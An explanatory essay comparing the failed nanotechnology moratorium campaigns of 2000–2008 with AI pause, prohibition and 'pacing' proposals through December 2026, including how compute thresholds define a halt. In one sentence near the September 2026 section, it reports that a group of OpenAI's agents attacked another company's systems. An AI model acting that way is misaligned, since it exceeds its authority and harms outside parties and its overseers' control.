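# What the failed calls for a nanotechnology moratorium suggest for proposals to pause AI

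## What did the critics of nanotechnology ask to stop, and what became of their calls?

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Between 2000 and the late 2000s, critics asked governments to halt parts of the field. Most of them wanted a moratorium, a halt to a named activity that lasts until stated conditions are met. No government imposed one. Since 2023, a growing and changing group of people has made similar demands about artificial intelligence, asking for development of the most capable systems to be paused, prohibited or slowed. The nanotechnology campaign is an obvious precedent, but it is hard to pin down because its members asked for several different things and the most active organisation reworded its demand more than once.

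### Sunscreen and self-copying machines

People used the word "nanotechnology" both for products already in the shops and for machines that nobody knew how to build.

The products contained nanomaterials, which have structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size. At that size an ordinary substance can behave in new ways. Titanium dioxide and zinc oxide make traditional sunscreen white, but particles a few tens of nanometres across are transparent and still block ultraviolet light, so sunscreen makers bought them in bulk. One American supplier, Nanophase, had shipped more than 250 tons of zinc oxide nanoparticles in one year, according to *No Small Matter!* (2002), a bulletin from ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada. The bulletin also lists a French tennis racquet that contained carbon nanotubes, straw-shaped molecules of pure carbon that were discovered in 1991 and are many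 times stronger than steel. Unlike the sunscreen ingredients, nanotubes had no larger version that regulators already knew. ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003) added burn dressings, car fuel lines and sunglasses, and counted more than 140 companies making nanoparticles. Critics worried most about free nanoparticles, which are not fixed inside a solid product, because people can inhale or absorb them and they can get into soil and water.

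Estimates of the size of the trade that critics wanted to halt depended on what counted as nanotechnology. In 2002 a consultancy, CMP Cientifica, put annual sales at $30 million, and a trade association, the NanoBusiness Alliance, put them at $45.5 billion. The ETC Group explained in a footnote that the trade association had included devices measured in micrometres, which are a thousand times larger than nanometres, while the consultancy had left out old products such as the soot-like carbon in car tyres.

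Molecular manufacturing, by contrast, was a proposal to build products atom by atom with molecular machines. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*. His machines, which he called assemblers, would make almost anything cheaply and might also copy themselves. "Grey goo" is the nickname for the disaster in which that copying runs out of control and the machines consume the living world. No one has ever built an assembler, and scientists disputed whether anyone could.

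A call to stop nanotechnology could therefore mean halting production of a sunscreen ingredient or banning research towards a machine that existed only in books.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

The first prominent call concerned the machines and came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics had become too dangerous to develop freely. Under robotics he included machines more intelligent than people, which he thought possible by 2030. He said he was not a Luddite. He had enjoyed reading Drexler in the 1980s, but physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist friend told him that circuits built from single molecules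 had become practical. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely" within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020.

Joy began by contrasting the new technologies with nuclear weapons, which few can attempt to build because they require rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies, he thought, would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or individuals. Their products could also copy themselves, so a single laboratory accident might be enough to cause such destruction. Drexler had suggested a defence, a sort of immune system of nanomachines spread through the biosphere, but Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself. He also considered escape to other planets, and asked who would be responsible for the people left behind. He concluded that the only realistic course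 was relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Unlike a moratorium, relinquishment has no built-in end, because if the knowledge itself is the hazard, no safety test can make it harmless. Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the international convention of 1972. He admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to police. Inspectors would need access to trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report violations even if they suffered for it.

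Joy's essay was alarmed, but he drafted no rule, set no date and did not tell any particular government what to do. As a next step, he wanted a wider discussion. He had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up.

### The ETC Group's moratorium

The ETC Group (Action Group on Erosion, Technology and Concentration) put a demand to governments. The organisation had campaigned against genetically modified crops under an earlier name, and it cared as much about corporate power and the livelihoods of poor farmers as about toxicology. It got an opportunity to make its case in March 2002, when researchers from Rice University in Texas told the US Environmental Protection Agency that nanoparticles had accumulated in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells could take them up. One of the researchers, Mark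 Wiesner, asked whether carbon nanotubes were "the next best thing to sliced bread or the next asbestos".

The group based *No Small Matter!* on that meeting and on a complaint about regulators. It pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration had treated nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen as a grade of an ingredient it had already approved, even though the appeal of the small particles was that they behaved differently. The group called on the heads of state due to meet at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg to declare "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials" and start a worldwide evaluation of the technology's effects on health, the environment and the economy. The masthead reads May/June 2002, but the footnotes cite conversations as late as 18 July, and Soenke Zehle (2002) reposted the text to a mailing list on 25 July,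 so the call dates from the second half of July. As worded, it would have allowed existing products to stay on sale and laboratory research to continue.

Six months later the group set out its position in full. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) runs to 80 pages, and its authors presented it in late January at the World Social Forum in Porto Alegre, Brazil. It closes with four recommendations:

1. Governments should declare an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials and open a transparent global process to evaluate them. The wording is almost that of July 2002.
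2. Molecular manufacturing should not go ahead, "even in the laboratory", without broad public understanding and assessment of it.
3. Governments should develop an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies (ICENT), along with ways of evaluating new technologies at national and local level.
4. The UN General Assembly should create a "UN Centre on Commerce and Technology" to monitor corporate power and advise on it. The group saw this as repairing a loss from the early 1990s, when the UN disbanded one body that watched multinational companies and gutted another that assessed technologies.

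The convention (ICENT) and the UN centre would not have stopped anything by themselves, yet Pat Mooney, ETC Group's executive director, made clear that ICENT ranked above both moratoriums (Semiconductor Digest, 2003). He also insisted that a moratorium could be short if scientists agreed on safety protocols and government oversight. When ETC Group announced the report, he complained that a powerful technology was developing in "an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum". Ranking the convention first is odd for the public face of a moratorium campaign. One plausible reading is that the group sought the halt partly as leverage to get an institution, though Mooney did not put it that way.

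The proposed ban on molecular manufacturing drew the quickest rebuttal. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee who had written on the regulation of nanotechnology, compared it to a moratorium on faster-than-light travel. "No one is doing it anyway," he said. The ETC Group's *The Big Down* also describes such engineering as "not yet possible". But the group disagreed that this made a ban pointless, and thought it unwise to dismiss research with so much money and so many industries behind it.

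By April 2003 the group had extended its demand to include research on existing materials. Toxicologists had just reported the first substantial animal tests of carbon nanotubes, with conflicting results. The group called those studies inadequate and inconclusive, but still argued in *No Small Matter II* that, with consumers already exposed and no agreed standards for laboratories, a mandatory moratorium was "the only reasonable policy response". The accompanying press release, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003), urged governments to adopt "a moratorium on laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles".

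ETC Group's position in the summer of 2003 is harder to establish. *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003), which the group dated July/August, calls for laboratory protocols to protect workers, toxicology studies, regulation of both research and sales, and again ICENT, but not for a moratorium. At about the same time, journalists were describing the group's position as a halt to all nanotechnology research until standard protocols for handling nanoparticles were in place. That version, in Scientific American's *Nanotech*, is broader than anything in the group's own texts. Jim Thomas, an ETC programme manager, told the magazine that agreeing on protocols need not take very long.

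On 8 July 2004, ETC Group called in *Nanotech* (2004) for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles in the laboratory and in any new commercial product until governments adopted "best practices" for research. It said it had been asking for this since mid-2002, but the 2002 text covered only commercial production. That November it went further on food, according to GMWatch's *New report after GM food here comes nano food* (2004), and asked for food, feed and drinks containing manufactured nanoparticles to be taken off the shelves.

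### Other voices, 2003 to 2008

The ETC Group was the most persistent critic, but not the only one. Greenpeace wanted a moratorium on nanoparticles that might escape into the environment. It found little support when it took that request to an industry congress in Munich, according to Chemistry World. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies military technology, spoke at the same seminar as Mooney and asked for a moratorium on implants without a medical purpose, as Times Higher Education's *Nanotechnology* reported. He also wanted the United States to slow, rather than stop, its military research. In July 2004, Britain's Trades Union Congress called instead for strong regulations to keep manufactured nanoparticles away from workers, as ETC Group's *UK Report* (2004) records.

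From 2006 to 2008 more organisations joined the critics, and regulation made up more of their demands. A statement on Indymedia UK (2006) in July 2006 still demanded a moratorium on "the commercial and environmental release of engineered nanomaterials", especially free nanoparticles, until a "robust body of scientific knowledge" existed on their effects. It also proposed time-limited approvals and monitoring of products after sale, on a timetable of "months not years". In January 2007 two campaigning groups, the International Center for Technology Assessment and Friends of the Earth, brought labour, environmental, consumer and women's health organisations together in Washington. George Kimbrell, a lawyer for the first group, describes the resulting declaration in *Governance of Nanotechnology and Nanomaterials*. It set out eight principles and was released on 31 July 2007 with more than 40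 signatories, a number that later passed 70. In Kimbrell's summary, the signatories want manufacturers to prove their products safe, regulators to treat nanomaterials as new substances, and independent reviewers to examine the safety data before anything reaches the market. The summary contains no general moratorium, but requiring a safety review before sale would have kept many products off the market, so the two positions were closer than their wording suggests.

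### What happened

No government imposed a moratorium on nanomaterials or molecular manufacturing, and the Johannesburg summit did not declare one. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering considered and rejected the idea in 2004, though they backed several narrower restrictions. The measures Kimbrell listed in 2009 were mostly schemes for collecting information. The United States, Britain and Denmark had asked companies to submit safety data voluntarily, and Canada had just made such reporting compulsory. None of these schemes stopped a company from making or selling a nanomaterial.

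In the United States, Congress was legislating to speed the field up. The Senate passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 18 November 2003 and the House followed two days later, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December, ten months after *The Big Down*. The White House's *President Bush Signs Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) explains that the act put the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme begun under Bill Clinton, into law and authorised four years of funding from the 2005 fiscal year. AIP's *Presidents Signs Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) gives the total as $3,677.7 million and the law's purpose as securing American "global leadership" in the field. An authorisation does not guarantee spending,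 since Congress still has to vote the money each year, but the president's request for the initiative had already grown from $710 million for 2003 to $849 million for 2004. By the ETC Group's own count, more than 30 national governments had started nanotechnology programmes.

Governments never created the convention that Mooney cared about most, either. Late in 2003 the ETC Group was drafting a text with partners and hoped to bring it before the United Nations the following year, according to Times Higher Education's *First large scale release of nanotechnology product into the environment provokes concern*. In July 2004 the group was still calling on governments to create a convention.

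## What have AI pause proposals asked for since 2023?

The best-known AI proposal, an open letter of March 2023, specified the length of the pause in months, which the ETC Group never did. Most later proposals have been less exact. Some people have asked for a prohibition with no date attached, and others for a temporary stop. Since July 2026, a growing number, including people who run AI companies, have asked for progress to slow down without stopping. News coverage often calls all of these requests a pause, but their immediate effects on a laboratory would differ.

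### Models, training runs and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a system such as ChatGPT responds to a user. Engineers set the weights through a training run, an automated process in which thousands of specialised chips work through data and adjust the weights a little at a time. Compute is the computing power this takes. People measure it in chips or in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations, and the largest runs need well over 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A finished model also uses compute to answer users, which the industry calls inference, but inference does not by itself make the model more capable.

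A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models yet built. Superintelligence, which does not exist yet, would outperform people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing AI above a stated level. A prohibition forbids something permanently or until someone shows that it is safe. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities while development continues.

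### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. Its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

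Work on weaker systems could continue. The institute wrote that it wanted a step back from the race towards ever-larger, unpredictable models, not a pause on AI development in general. During the six months, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle who is liable when AI causes harm.

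The institute borrowed part of its case from OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. "That point is now," the institute replied. But the institute was asking for a stop, not the slower growth OpenAI had described. The difference between slowing and stopping came up again three years later in the argument over pacing.

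A footnote lists technologies that society had already paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses or bacteria new abilities to study them. Nanotechnology, which had never been paused, is not on the list.

By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, but the laboratories kept training larger models and no government imposed a pause. When the institute launched its next campaign, the technology news site The Decoder wrote that the letter had made headlines but "had no impact on the pace of the industry".

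### A prohibition on superintelligence

That next campaign began on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. It consisted of a thirty-word statement whose signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The statement sets no duration for the ban and names no body to enforce it or to decide when scientists agree.

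Signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. In the terms of the nanotechnology debate, the statement is a call for a moratorium, despite Russell's description. It doesn't go as far as Joy's relinquishment, because the signatories allow that superintelligence might one day be acceptable.

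The 2025 statement was in one way milder than the 2023 letter, which would have stopped training runs that companies were about to start. The statement concerned a system that nobody had built, and the institute wanted developers to keep making AI tools for health, energy and education.

### A treaty on paper

A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, set out how such a ban could work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition of states led jointly by the United States and China. These two would be the first members of an executive council, and the coalition would try to bring in nearly every other country.

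The draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could train freely below 10²². The upper limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model. It would stop companies from repeating the training runs for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using the AI they already had.

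A limit on compute would weaken over time, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The coalition would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

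Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. The coalition could press reluctant countries with sanctions, export controls and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will for such measures does not yet exist. They offer the draft so that it is ready if that changes. It covers the questions of what, how long and who far more fully than the two public statements do. But like the ETC Group's proposed convention, it depends on an institution that governments would first have to create.

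### Data centres, conditions and the word "pacing"

In an early attempt at a pause in the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on 25 March 2026 for a federal moratorium on AI data centres, the sites that house the chips. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would restrict the supply of compute, not the models themselves.

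In June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) presented this as a call for a pause, though the terms read more like preconditions. The protest group Stop the AI Race has turned the same idea into a demand that the head of every major laboratory commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan, who publicly supported the group, admired the demand because it was simple and the companies could conceivably meet it.

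The industry adopted the word "pacing" in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that development. The signatories wanted the option of gaining time, and they believed that the tools to do so did not yet exist. Read strictly, their request would not itself slow or stop development.

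About a week later, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project tried to fill in the detail for the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, and it offers the government four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which officials could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. A milder rule would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. A third option would let companies use AI in their own research only after a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause an irreversible catastrophe. The group's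 worked example comes to roughly a 1% chance per company per month, which the group itself describes as enormously high.

By that definition, a pause is the strictest form of pacing. Others who adopted the word "pacing" have used it to rule out a pause.

### September 2026

Sanders first asked AI companies to pause development. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported on 10 August that he had written to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, telling them to pause and warning that senators would act if they did not. He reminded them of their own promises, such as OpenAI's to "halt further development" if its systems reached a critical level of capability before strong safeguards were ready. At the start of September he argued for a global pause, but The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* (2026) pointed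 out that he had not said how long it would last or what would allow work to restart.

On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the forthcoming Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, but the announcement does not make the domestic pause conditional on them.

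Of these proposals, the permanent ban comes closest to Joy's relinquishment, because no later finding of safety would lift it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose one. OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, the same day.

That week the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter addressed directly to the laboratories. Its signatories asked the companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate and third parties could verify. The signatories did not see the framework as a substitute for government action, but they turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than legislators could act.

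Amodei (2026) joined in around 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that it is. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems.

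His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
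3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. Slowing down to study them would have been like investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought people could learn far more from current models, and he estimated that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. That is the closest the essay comes to giving a duration, but it refers to a delay in reaching those levels, not a period in which laboratories would stop work.

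The proposal quickly drew public support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). When a CBS interviewer raised the Sanders–Casar bill on 13 September, Amodei rejected it. The Chinese journalist Long recounts in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* that Amodei called a complete ban the wrong direction because people would never get the medical breakthroughs.

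Campaigners outside the companies asked for both a ban and a slowdown. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the activist Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. Online video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them asked for less. Their statement, on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but gives no speed, level of capability or date. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn.

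### A lawsuit and a second essay

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued for a halt in San Francisco Superior Court, a route that required neither a treaty nor a new law. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), they asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes the target more narrowly as the most advanced models. The plaintiffs sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, and the practices they call unlawful include pursuing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If they won, a court would enforce the halt, but only against the companies they had sued. Neither account mentions an end date for the halt.

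Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

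Some of these measures resemble pauses. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists a "60- to 90-day pause" among them. During that time, a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop the next one, but it could still sell the new model, and its staff could still work on the successor with older tools. Anthropic has been trying a 14-day version on itself, as Yang (2026) reported from China in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. The company also postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of a training run, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment work. This postponement does hold up training itself, but only for a single model at one company.

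Amodei also wants the US government to have the power to halt advanced AI development temporarily for safety reasons, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026). This is only just compatible with opposing a pause, since he wants officials to be able to use that power when something goes wrong but does not want them to use it now. The 1,171 employees had asked for much the same in July, when they wrote of needing the option to buy time.

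### December 2026

A week later, on 6 December, Amodei qualified his position, writing on social media that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a pause that was truly global and verifiable. It would have to include China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). Amodei put the chances at "very low" but said "we should try", as International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reported. He doubted that such a halt would last and thought a worldwide slowdown more realistic. The means he listed included national regulation and controls on chip exports, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

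This does not obviously fit with "undesirable". His worry about authoritarian states would mostly disappear if they had verifiably stopped too. The benefits would still be lost for a while, but presumably he would accept that. Either way, he had moved close to the Stop the AI Race demand, though the protesters want a public commitment from each company and he was endorsing an agreement that somebody else would have to negotiate.

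No general pause is in force, and no government has ordered one. As of the day after the non-profits sued, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Congress had not regulated frontier AI by mid-November, though Democrats who had just won control of it were stressing the need to do so. Yang reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants global rules on AI safety and hopes to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to get them. Amodei has welcomed that effort.

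The table sets out the main proposals by date.

| Date | Who asked | Kind | What would stop or slow | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, then governments |
| October 2025 | The same institute | Prohibition | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not stated |
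| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Prohibition | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Possibly decades | Coalition led by the US and China |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Pacing | Nothing yet; asks for the tools to slow down | Not stated | US government, with other countries |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Prohibition and pause | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Permanently; until a regulator has rules | New federal agency |
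| September 2026 | Amodei | Pacing | Growth in capabilities | Not stated | Evaluators, companies, then governments |
| Autumn 2026 | Team Human | Pacing | AI progress worldwide | Not stated | International agreements |
| November 2026 | Four non-profits | Court-ordered halt | New models at the companies sued | Not stated | California court |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Pacing | Use of each new model to build the next | 60 to 90 days per model | US government |
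| December 2026 | Amodei | Pause, if global | Frontier development, including in China | Not stated | A verifiable agreement |

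## What exactly was to stop, and until when?

No one can enforce a halt until someone specifies which activities it covers and what would end it. The nanotechnology campaigners had trouble with both. People who want to pause or pace AI face almost the same problem in deciding what would end a halt, but a different one in deciding what it covers.

### A field defined by size

In July 2004 the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a study of nanotechnology for the British government. They defined the nanoscale as running from about 0.2 nanometres, the size of an atom, to 100 nanometres. They found that the field's activities had only this small scale in common, so they preferred the plural "nanotechnologies". Their definition covered the nanoparticles in sunscreen, but also the thin coatings on self-cleaning windows and the features on computer chips, which manufacturers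 had been making at that scale for 20 years. Chemists had been making polymers from nanoscale units for even longer.

A government that halted nanotechnology in this sense would have closed the semiconductor industry, which no campaigner wanted. The ETC Group's own term, "atomtechnology", was no narrower. According to Semiconductor Digest, it meant a spectrum of techniques for manipulating molecules, atoms and subatomic particles to produce materials, a definition that, read literally, covers most of chemistry.

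Size is also a poor guide to danger. The two academies said small particles behave differently because they have more surface area for their weight (halving a particle's diameter doubles its surface area per gram) and because quantum effects become important towards the bottom of the size range. Neither effect has a threshold at 100 nanometres. The academies linked toxicity to surface area and to how reactive the surface is, which a coating can raise or lower. Carbon nanotubes worried them partly because they are shaped like asbestos fibres. Almost all the concerns they heard were about free particles, not those fixed inside a product.

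Glenn Reynolds, the law professor who had mocked the proposed ban on molecular manufacturing, told Semiconductor Digest that regulators should judge nanomaterials by their characteristics, not their manufacturing process. He was arguing against the moratorium, and he thought researchers already regulated themselves well. But the principle supports neither side, because a regulator who followed it could still ban a particular particle outright.

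Andrew Maynard, a scientist who specialised in the risks of nanotechnology, came to a similar view after initially wanting a regulatory definition of nanomaterials. In a 2011 commentary in *Nature*, he argued against a single definition because no one size limit would pick out the materials that posed new risks. He wanted regulators to work from a list of attributes, with values that would trigger closer attention.

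The European Commission adopted a definition that year anyway. It counted a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. If 60 of every 100 particles in a powder are 50 nanometres across and the other 40 are 500, the whole powder is a nanomaterial, even though the small particles make up about 0.15% of its weight, because each large particle weighs as much as 1,000 small ones. The Commission based the definition on size alone, regardless of hazard, and included natural and accidental particles. In 2022 it limited the definition to solid particles and removed an option to lower the 50% threshold where there were safety concerns.

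That is workable for a label or a reporting duty. It would be a bad boundary for a halt, because it would stop harmless pigments and allow a toxic powder in which only 40% of the particles were small enough.

The ETC Group's original wording avoided some of this by covering only *new* nanomaterials in *commercial* production. But the group's dispute with American regulators over sunscreen was about what counted as "new".

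### How the demand grew

The moratorium proposed in July 2002 would not have required a university laboratory to change anything. By April 2003 the ETC Group wanted laboratories to stop using synthetic nanoparticles too, which made it much easier to describe the group as being against research.

Critics had started doing so before the change. On 1 February 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group in New York, responded to *The Big Down*, ETC's report of late January. *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* opens by condemning any decision "to halt all research and development into nanotechnology". Its second sentence describes ETC's recommendation as something much narrower, a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials.

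The center had some excuse, because ETC did want molecular manufacturing stopped even in the laboratory. The center objected more specifically to that demand, arguing that a global shutdown would drive the research underground and might create a dangerous black market. Mike Treder, the center's president, also complained that ETC's report moved from biotechnology to ordinary nanomaterials and then to molecular machines as though one argument could cover them all. I think that complaint was fair, because ETC invited people to answer the broadest version of its case by putting sunscreen and self-copying machines in one document.

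Small changes in wording also did damage. In July 2004 the group asked for a moratorium covering laboratories and new commercial products. Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004), a report from the European Union's research news service, describes the moratorium as covering "any commercial products". Dropping the word "new" turns a demand to halt product launches into one that would also withdraw products already on sale, such as sunscreen.

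The Future of Life Institute tried to prevent this in 2023 by writing in its letter that it did not want a pause on AI development in general. The precaution only partly worked. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* quotes the demand accurately, but then warns of delays to drug development, climate modelling and weather forecasting. Much of that work uses specialised systems far smaller than GPT-4, which the proposed pause would not have covered. Brookings had a stronger argument about language models for education and legal services, because the pause would have delayed better general-purpose models for those uses.

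Proposals for "pacing" AI are now vague too. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what the word means in practice, so opponents attack demands that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. He distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress a company may make at a time. He expects that if nobody works out the details, frightened politicians will choose something blunt, such as shutting down a laboratory or two.

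### Defining the dangerous kind of AI

"More powerful than GPT-4" could refer to how much compute went into a system or to what the system can do. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, though the research group Epoch AI later estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Brookings asked what metric a regulator would use, who would measure it, and whether the rule would also cover techniques for building powerful AI with less training. A rough comparison with a famous product might have been enough for a six-month pause agreed among a handful of companies, but it would not have lasted as law.

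Governments have preferred numerical thresholds, based on the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law later that year. Crossing these thresholds brings duties, such as testing a model or reporting serious incidents, but none of the rules requires a developer to stop work.

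The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does use compute to define which training must stop. They chose a number because quantitative caps head off arguments over the meaning of words, as when the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons in 1974. They would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their definitions also rule out some obvious ways around the cap. A company could not escape it by calculating in a less precise number format, and a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

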